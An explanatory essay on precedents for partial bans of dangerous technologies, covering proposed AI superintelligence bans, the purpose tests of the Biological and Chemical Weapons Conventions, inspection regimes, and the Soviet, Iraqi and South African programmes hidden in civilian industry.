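# Precedents for banning a technology's most dangerous form while permitting its benign uses

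## What it means to ban one form of a technology

A partial ban forbids one form or use of a technology and leaves the rest legal. Under the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, for instance, a factory may make chlorine to purify drinking water but not to fill shells, and a country may run nuclear power stations after promising never to build a bomb. Governments have written partial bans for pathogens, chemicals, uranium, firearms, human embryos, encryption and computers. Most of the difficulty with a partial ban lies in its dividing line, the test that separates what it forbids from what it permits.

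Partial bans mainly concern dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. A partial ban can outlaw only the harmful uses, whereas a total ban would also outlaw the peaceful ones. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five international agreements on such technologies and found that some encourage countries to join by offering help with peaceful uses. The bodies that police nuclear and chemical weapons, for example, also help their members with civilian nuclear energy and chemistry.

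A technology is seldom a single thing. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, treats nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each as a group of related devices, systems and technical knowledge. A ban can cover one member of such a group and leave the others legal. Whether a ban is partial therefore depends on how broadly the technology is described. For example, the chemical weapons treaty bans all chemical weapons but only some uses of chemistry. The broader description is more useful because the banned and permitted forms share ingredients, equipment and trained people, so anyone working legally on the permitted form is already some way towards the banned one.

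Some proposals for artificial intelligence would forbid superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) or general autonomous agents, while permitting tool AI (AI limited to bounded tasks under human direction). The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and it now has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its preface praises "innovative AI tools". In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar split in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed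 by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported at the time that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both supporters and opponents of such a law have reason to ask whether the boundaries of similar bans have stayed where legislators set them.

### Total bans, licences and safety standards

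Road law shows how a partial ban differs from a total ban, a licence and a safety standard. A town that closes a street to motor vehicles has imposed a total ban on that street. A driving licence allows people to drive if they apply and pass a test. The requirement that every car have working brakes is a safety standard, which specifies how cars must be built and permits any that comply. A speed limit is a partial ban because it forbids one way of driving and permits the others.

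Licensing systems, safety standards and partial bans differ in what people can do when the law prohibits something they want. Under a licensing system, they can apply for permission, which an official may grant. Under a safety standard, they can change the design. Under a partial ban, neither option helps as long as what they want remains in the banned category.

These categories can overlap. A licence that the authority never grants amounts to a ban, as does a standard that no product can meet, and a ban with enough exceptions begins to work like a licence. Legislators also combine them in a single bill. According to Cappelletti, the Sanders and Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. The prohibition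 is a partial ban, the pause is a temporary partial ban, and the approval requirement is a licence. Evidence about how bans have worked is more relevant to the prohibition and the pause than to the approval requirement.

### Seven kinds of dividing line

Lawmakers and diplomats have drawn their lines in at least seven ways.

| Dividing line | What settles whether an act is legal | Example |
|---|---|---|
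| Purpose | What the maker or holder intends | The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids toxic chemicals for use as weapons and permits them for medicine and research. |
| Quantity or concentration | A measured amount | The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and no higher. |
| Mechanism | How the device works | US federal law counts a gun as a machine gun if it fires more than one shot at a single function of the trigger. |
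| Expected result | What a competent person would predict | In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make certain viruses more dangerous to mammals. |
| Time limit | Elapsed time | Britain's embryo law of 1990 allowed licensed researchers to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for 14 days and no longer. |
| Final step | Whether someone takes the last action in a sequence | Britain licenses laboratory research that edits the genes of human embryos and forbids anyone to place an edited embryo in a womb. |
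| List of items or recipients | Whether a name appears on the list | The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods whose export they control. |

Many real rules combine several of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for one, backs its purpose test with lists of named chemicals.

The seven dividing lines differ most in how much judgement they require. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, contrasts a rule, under which a few specified facts decide the outcome, with a standard, under which a judge applies a general principle to all the circumstances. The terms "fixed rule" and "open standard" avoid confusion with safety standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a fixed rule, because only the driver's speed determines whether it has been broken. A law against driving faster than is reasonable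 is an open standard. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and the seven dividing lines fall at different points along it. Time limits and concentrations are near the fixed end, because they can be measured with a clock or a laboratory instrument. Purpose and expected result are near the open end, because someone has to judge an intention or a forecast. A mechanism or a final step is usually easy to identify, unless an engineer deliberately designs a borderline case. Lists are very clear about the goods they name but give no guidance on goods that nobody has thought of yet.

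Neither fixed rules nor open standards are better in general. Fixed rules take more effort at the start, because drafters have to think through cases before they arise, but that effort is worthwhile where similar cases recur often. Open standards leave the work to whoever decides the dispute, and they suit fields where the facts vary widely or the right answer changes over time. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is not worth its price one year but is well worth it the next, because the technology has become cheaper. A fixed rule that excused manufacturers for leaving the device out would become wrong in the second year, and someone would have to amend it. This problem arises constantly in laws about fast-moving technology.

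Open standards have their own weakness, because people interpret ambiguous facts in their own favour. Drivers tend to believe their own speed is reasonable, and a government laboratory deciding whether its work on a pathogen is defensive would probably favour itself in the same way.

### Proxies and their two errors

A fixed rule usually works through a proxy, a measurable property that the rule regulates in place of the harm itself. Inspectors can measure how far a government has enriched its uranium, but not whether it wants to build a bomb. AI policy often uses the computing power that goes into training a model as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. With a proxy, regulators can check compliance, and people can know in advance whether they are breaking the law.

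A rule built on a proxy is commonly both overinclusive, forbidding harmless things, and underinclusive, missing harmful ones. Korobkin imagines a town that wants to let people sleep and so prohibits noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after ten at night. Someone who plays a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, breaks no law. The limit may even make matters worse if it encourages people to turn the volume up to just below it. An example of overinclusion is a rule that makes every manufacturer of a product fit a particular safety device, including those whose designs make the device redundant.

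Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the town lowers its limit to 70 decibels, it will catch the man with the stereo, but also many gatherings that disturb nobody. A proxy that tracks the harm more closely reduces both kinds of error, but such a proxy is not always available.

How much the errors matter depends on the stakes on each side. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park is overinclusive, since some rubbish rots harmlessly, but Korobkin thinks this hardly matters because carrying an apple core home is almost no trouble. Dual-use technologies are rarely such an easy case. A rule on uranium can be so broad that it prevents electricity generation, or so narrow that it allows material for a bomb. Because both errors are serious, seemingly minor disputes over a definition or a decimal point are often about which error to accept.

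The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has already drawn criticism for banning too much. It would forbid superintelligence and any system that shows one of several listed "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. An opinion piece, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), notes that the sponsors describe present models as already able to automate such research, and concludes that, by this description, the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories have today. This reading of the text seems fair. But the bill's breadth is a mistake only if those systems are harmless enough to leave alone, and the sponsors, who also want a pause, evidently doubt that they are.

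### Four questions for judging a partial ban

Whether a partial ban worked is really several questions, and a rule can do well on one and badly on the next.

1. Did the forbidden form stay rare among those bound by the rule?
2. Did the permitted uses survive?
3. Did the test stay stable?
4. Would the outcome have been the same without the rule?

The line between a technology's banned and permitted forms has held if the banned form stayed rare, the permitted uses continued, and the test for telling them apart survived pressure to change. A fourth question is whether the law was responsible, since a line can hold for unrelated reasons.

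A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for dangerous driving, though the two are only loosely related. In a study of US speed management, the National Academies observed that the risk a driver's choice of speed imposes on others varies with the class of road. That risk is probably small on rural interstates, where traffic flows freely and vehicles have fewer chances to get in each other's way. Driving at 70 miles per hour on an empty interstate may endanger almost nobody, but driving at 50 in fog on the same road may kill someone, even though it is well within the limit.

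On the first question, the speed limit does poorly where it matters most. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, reports that drivers frequently disregard the lower limits in urban areas, and that speeding-related deaths are highest on urban roads other than interstates. The question covers only those "bound by the rule" because a racing driver on a private track is no evidence against a limit on public highways. Likewise, a state that never signed a treaty has not broken it, though it may well show that the treaty covers too few states. Answering the question also requires a way to detect violations, such as police radar. Among the agreements that Wasil and colleagues examined, those on nuclear and chemical weapons provide for inspections, but the one on biological weapons does not, which they think has undermined it. Without a way to check, an absence of known violations is weak evidence that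 the forbidden thing is rare.

The second question is easy here, since people still drive. It would be harder if the law replaced the posted limit with an open standard, such as "a reasonable speed". Drivers would then have to guess what was legal, and Korobkin expects that some cautious ones would drive well below any dangerous speed for fear of a fine. A partial ban on a technology can deter people from legal work in the same way.

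American speed limits have a mixed record on the third. Congress imposed a national maximum of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel during an oil crisis, allowed 65 on rural interstates in 1987, and abolished the national limit in 1995. Montana then went back to requiring a "reasonable and prudent" speed by day, until its supreme court struck the provision down in 1998 as too vague. A test can also change in practice while its wording stays the same. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital, Korobkin would still call the limit a rule. But once the excuses become frequent and unpredictable, or the police enforce the limit only at random, it has become an open standard.

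Stability can also be a bad sign. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked attempts to update the Arrangement's control lists. A list that nobody can amend is stable, but it misses more products each year as new ones appear. So a test's survival counts in its favor only while the test still picks out roughly the right things.

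The last question is the hardest to answer. If nearly everyone on a rural interstate keeps below 65, the speed limit may be the reason, or most of them might have driven at 64 anyway. The National Academies thought that drivers on such roads normally have enough information to choose an appropriate speed for themselves, and NHTSA notes that drivers judge what speed is safe partly from other road users. Researchers could test the limit's effect by comparing the same road before and after a change in the limit, or two similar roads with different limits. This is feasible because there are thousands of miles of highway to study.

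Treaties seldom allow such a comparison, and the usual substitute is to check the outcome against a forecast made before the rule took effect. In the 1960s, Vermeer recounts, President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since had the ability to make or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The gap between the forecast and the count is some evidence that the rules made a difference, but Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, or expense and the protection of allies may have deterred most governments from acquiring the bomb even without a treaty.

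## Bans defined by purpose: biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 both define their bans by purpose. A laboratory or factory may keep anthrax or chlorine for a peaceful purpose, provided the kind and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion.

### Type, quantity and purpose

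Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Article I, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) reprints in *Biological Weapons Convention*, names two such purposes, preventing disease and protection, and leaves the rest open. The article also forbids any quantity of weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

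The CWC begins by treating everything poisonous as a weapon and then lets most of it go. Article II, as published by the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, a description that fits bleach and many medicines. Four kinds of purpose are acceptable:

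- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone
- law enforcement, including riot control

Even then, the types and quantities of chemicals must be consistent with the purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that this objective element guards against abuse of the test of intent. Suppose an army says it keeps sarin, a nerve agent, for testing gas masks. A few grams would suit that purpose, but ten tonnes would not. If the army claimed instead to be making a pesticide, the type of chemical would be inconsistent with that purpose, since sarin is far too deadly to use on a farm.

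The BWC's wording relies even less on stated intent. It bans member states from holding agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. In practice, this test probably gives much the same results as a test of intent, because a government that has to justify a stock will do so by stating a purpose.

### Why the drafters avoided a closed list

The CWC defines chemical weapons by purpose, although a closed list of banned poisons would have been easier to apply. Arms Control Law's blog post *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) explains that most toxic chemicals have both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the treaty had to cover chemicals nobody had yet invented. The case for a definition based on purpose was at least as strong in biology. The UN General Assembly approved the text of the BWC in December 1971, two years before scientists made the first genetically engineered bacterium.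 Members had still not amended the treaty by 2021, when the law professor Tuzmukhamedov wrote an introduction to it for the UN.

The CWC banned the use of Novichok nerve agents as weapons before they appeared on its lists. Soviet chemists developed this family, which is thought to include more than 100 chemical structures. None of them was listed when someone used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but they were still illegal as weapons because poisoning a man is not a permitted purpose. Russia, which denied any involvement, treated the lists as central to what the treaty prohibits, according to Arms Control Law. Members added Novichok agents to the strictest list with effect from June 2020, so a ban limited to listed chemicals would have left them legal for the treaty's first 23 years.

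### Four hard cases

Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject it to relax overactive muscles, and cosmetic clinics use it to smooth wrinkles. Both treaties apply to it because a toxin is a poisonous chemical made by a living thing. A flat ban would have deprived patients of a useful drug. The criterion is fairly easy to apply to the toxin because medical and military quantities differ enormously. A vial of the medicine contains a few billionths of a gram of toxin, so a laboratory with half a kilogram could not plausibly be supplying clinics.

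An inspector can learn almost nothing about the purpose of a chlorine stock from its size, because waterworks and plastics factories use chlorine by the tonne and a single cylinder can kill the people in a building. Arms Control Law considers chlorine a chemical weapon if anyone releases it in war, in a terrorist attack or in any other deliberate attempt to harm a person or animal. This is surely the right reading of the treaty, but it leaves the ban on possession with little practical force, because the first evidence of what a cylinder was for often comes when a helicopter drops it on a town.

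Under the CWC, police may use tear gas and other riot-control agents for law enforcement, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. The treaty defines these agents as unlisted chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. One reason for the stricter rule in war is that soldiers cannot tell whether a cloud of gas is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate with chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* describes concern that the boundaries between law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict may blur, and reports a related debate about stronger chemicals that incapacitate people. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such a chemical into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the CWC's members narrowed the law-enforcement exemption without amending the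 treaty, by deciding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement.

Defensive research is the hardest case, because a laboratory that tests vaccines, masks or detectors needs some of the agent it is defending against. The CWC lists protection among its permitted purposes, and its definition of a weapons factory excludes a single small-scale facility where a member may make the most dangerous chemicals for those purposes. Tuzmukhamedov reads the BWC as not banning defensive research, whether or not such research counts as peaceful. Limiting quantity is a much weaker check on living agents than on chemicals and toxins, because living agents can multiply. The vial of anthrax that a vaccine team needs could also seed a large fermenter, so more depends on judging the laboratory's intentions.

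### What inspectors can check

The main objection to the general-purpose criterion is that inspectors have to infer purpose. They can identify the bacteria in a fermenter and measure the volume, but they cannot observe what the owner intends to do with them. Defenders reply that the criterion, unlike a list, never goes out of date. Both points are correct, and the CWC accommodates both by using an open standard based on purpose for its ban and fixed lists, called schedules, to guide inspections.

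| Schedule | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons or a high risk of becoming weapons, and little or no peaceful use | Sarin; also a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used against cancer |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks |
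| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, a gas weapon of the First World War and now a raw material for plastics |
| None | Every other toxic chemical, which the purpose test still covers | Chlorine |

Under the guidelines reprinted in OPCW (2019), members deciding whether to list a chemical in Schedule 1 should consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, and whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty's aims. A chemical's legal uses also affect how closely inspectors watch it. The treaty uses numerical limits as proxies for purpose too. Its definition of a chemical weapons factory excludes plants that can make less than one tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical a year. It also excludes declared and inspected plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 percent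 of the output.

Members declare the plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop them. The suspected government may keep inspectors out of parts of the site but not all of it, and inspectors may question anyone who works there.

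No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection by March 2018, when Arms Control Law considered whether Britain might do so over the Salisbury attack. Britain would have needed very precise information about where someone had made or stored the poison, which would be hard to get if the batch was small and recent. The power to request an inspection may still deter a government from building a large plant, but it offers less protection against a few grams made in an ordinary laboratory.

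The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no schedules, inspectors or organisation of its own. Since the 1980s its members have been politically committed to exchanging information about their laboratories, defence programmes and vaccine plants. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States and three other countries have a veto. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the unit that supports the treaty.

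### The failed protocol of 2001

Members of the BWC tried to close this gap with a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have required declarations and visits. Negotiators in Geneva worked on it for six and a half years and had a 218-page compromise text by 2001. On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept the protocol, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said that no other country present opposed the text. The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to stop the protocol.

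In his speech, printed in full in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued that the CWC was the wrong model for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which are recognisable because they handle corrosive and poisonous materials. Inspectors can visit each of them, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that the number kept changing. Members would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat.

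Mahley also objected that visits would endanger commercial and defence secrets. A vaccine company's production capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. This objection is compatible with the complaint that inspectors would find nothing useful, because a company breaking the ban could remove the evidence before a visit, and inspectors could still see trade secrets at companies that obeyed it.

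The speech argues convincingly that inspection could not prove compliance, but less convincingly that weak inspection would be worse than none. A cheating government would have had to falsify declarations, brief its staff and worry about a visit, any of which a defector or an intelligence agency might notice. Mahley answered that such a small chance of discovery would deter nobody. The protocol might have failed anyway, because some delegations wanted it to abolish the separate export-control groups to which the United States belonged. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's biological weapons policy, replied that it would have embraced the protocol.

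### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the BWC's members set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific review and help with peaceful uses. The group, too, works by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report and with about half of the draft agreed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the meetings. By the end of the August 2026 session, members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least provisionally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

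The talks are further from an inspection system than this figure suggests. The verification passages that members settled in August list topics for future discussions. Members may also abandon the agreed parts of the text if they cannot agree on the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process could implode without agreement.

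The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report before a review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

The American position may have shifted. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening rather than analyse the details of the proposal. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an essay on the arms-control site The Trench, was more sceptical. The sceptical view seems stronger so far. An AI system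 could sort through far more data than a team of inspectors, but it would need the data first, and in 2001 the United States refused to expose that kind of information.

### The record

Chemical weapons are much rarer than they were when the CWC took effect in 1997. Its 193 members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States eliminated the last of it in July 2023. Such a large reduction would have been hard to confirm without inspectors, who watched the destruction and checked the amounts.

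The worst breach was in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over its declared stockpile but continued to use chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators attributed several later attacks to government forces, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine at Douma in 2018. They also found that Islamic State, an armed group that was not party to any treaty, had used mustard gas. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Wasil and colleagues note that Russian vetoes in the Security Council blocked stronger action.

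Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, and OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. In 2024 the US government determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW at first said the evidence it had received was insufficiently substantiated. That November it reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but it did not say who had fired it. Russia has lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council.

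These cases show weaknesses in the CWC's enforcement more than in its purpose test. Syria denied the attack at Douma rather than claiming that the chlorine was for purifying water. Russia likewise denied poisoning Skripal, although its emphasis on the schedules did challenge the test to some extent. A government that lies about what happened can break a ban however the ban is defined. The purpose test is weakest before an attack, when the owner of stored chlorine or tear gas can point to a legitimate use for it.

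The BWC's record is harder to judge. It has 189 members, according to UNODA, and CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. But the Soviet Union and Iraq ran large secret programmes after signing, and other members could be doing the same today. Some governments might also have done without biological weapons even if there were no treaty, because the weapons are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that uses them. The United States gave up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed.

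Permitted work has clearly survived the bans. Biotechnology was barely an industry in 1972, and by 2001 the United States had the thousands of relevant sites that Mahley described. Chemical companies still sell chlorine and phosgene in bulk. The remaining complaints are about transfers between countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments want easier transfers of biological materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse transfers that could help someone build a weapon.

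## Weapons programmes hidden in civilian industry

A ban based on purpose lets civilian laboratories and factories keep the microbes, equipment and trained staff that a weapons programme would need. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa each hid a biological weapons programme in such places. Some of the sites also did real civilian work, so a visitor who saw vaccines or animal feed being made learned little about whether the site also did weapons work.

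### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, soon after deciding to expand the biological weapons programme that the treaty would outlaw. The programme dated from the 1920s, but by the late 1960s some defence ministry officials thought it was producing little. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped revive it by arguing that the United States would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Ovchinnikov may mainly have wanted money for Soviet biology, which lagged behind the West's. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

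A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which was operating by 1974. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk made ordinary microbiological products but could switch to weapons in wartime, so an inspector visiting in peacetime might have found no weapons. By 1988 Biopreparat ran about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture, in addition to five military sites.

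Very few officials knew about the programme. Zilinskas writes that it was even more secret than the nuclear programme, because nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, were not about to become illegal. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. This was false, but the US government had encouraged the belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign implying that it had a clandestine programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

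An early visit did not correct the mistake. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the tour was superficial. The Americans had closed their programme, but a visitor could not tell from empty rooms whether the work had moved elsewhere.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, about 850 miles east of Moscow. The outbreak affected 94 people and killed at least 64 of them, according to PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The cover story was plausible because livestock catch anthrax naturally and people can catch it by eating infected meat. Some influential American scientists believed it, although officials in the Carter administration suspected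 a leak.

Records collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the first report in the West came six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. But Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, realised immediately that food could not be the cause, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

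The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson and the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin then used the victims' whereabouts and the weather to trace the spores to a narrow zone downwind of the military site, a pattern that bad meat would not produce. "You can concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible," Meselson said, in a report carried by the NZ Herald.

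Questions about the accident therefore took 13 years to settle, and the accident pointed to only one military compound. Outsiders could not tell from it that dozens of civilian institutes were also involved.

### Defectors and the trilateral visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. American and British intelligence agencies already had considerable evidence of a Soviet programme, but David Kelly, a British weapons inspector writing in the Verification Yearbook (2002), thought only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get senior policymakers' attention. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit Biopreparat.

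Negotiations over the terms lasted long enough for the Soviet hosts to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors toured four institutes. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that some suspicious machines were for grinding salt. When a Soviet team visited four American sites that December, it saw the dilapidated remains of a programme abandoned in 1969 and accused the United States of keeping it in reserve.

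In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States formalised the visits in the Trilateral Agreement. By then a second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, had reached the United States. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had taken part in the earlier visits on the Soviet side, and he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors.

The agreement allowed visits to any non-military biological site, in principle at a day's notice, but each round covered only four sites. Because Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, visitors to Berdsk and Omutninsk could inspect the other suspicious organisations on the grounds only by giving up a visit elsewhere. They still found production halls hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines, which no ordinary pharmaceutical factory needs. Kelly judged that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of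 the sites but did not provide a "smoking gun".

Russia insisted on return visits, and these alarmed American industry. In February 1994 the drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly counts the industry's reaction among the reasons the United States rejected the BWC protocol seven years later. A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went better. Russia suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had only packaged a vaccine made elsewhere. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors enough access to show that it had never done prohibited work.

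The talks broke down mainly over military laboratories, which Russia refused to open. It also never gave a full account of the Soviet programme. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply, and the process ended. The visits had brought some benefits, including the dismantling of equipment at Obolensk, but Kelly was unsure how much of the change at Biopreparat was due to them. Some institutes had turned to civilian work because they had run out of money.

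### Al Hakam

UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee biological and chemical disarmament. UNSCOM could inspect sites at short notice, demand documents and install monitoring equipment, while trade sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. Yet Iraq hid its offensive biological programme for nearly five years, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team that investigated after the invasion of 2003.

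The main factory was Al Hakam, where Iraq had begun mass-producing anthrax in 1989. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that it made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops. Their samples of both were professionally made, and the Middle East Policy Council observes that, on the face of it, there was "no reason to believe otherwise". A later United Nations account (2003) says that inspectors noticed in 1991 that some Iraqi sites were capable of weapons work, but found no conclusive evidence that they had done any. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group that the insecticide had been a pretext for keeping the equipment.

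The plant had design features that were unnecessary for making animal feed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its tanks were also much too small. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that most commercial producers would scoff at them. Neither point proved that the plant was not a feed factory, since a country under sanctions might plausibly run a badly designed one with whatever tanks it could get. UNSCOM required monthly records of the plant's raw materials, water use and quality checks, and the staff supplied them.

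The story finally lost credibility when inspectors learned that Iraq had imported large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for medical use, but it had bought far more than its hospitals needed, and the papers it produced to explain the surplus were forged. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* recounts that in March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift the sanctions, and that this evidence convinced them Iraq was hiding something large.

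Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents for offensive purposes, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it quickly admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm with boxes of documents that it said Kamel had hidden there. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

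Even these disclosures were incomplete. In September 1997 Iraq submitted what it called a full and final declaration, which gave a false place and date for the destruction of some warheads, according to The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but UNSCOM could not verify this because no inspectors were present.

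### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme, in 1981. Its military worked through front companies that looked like private businesses. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work and took on commercial testing as cover.

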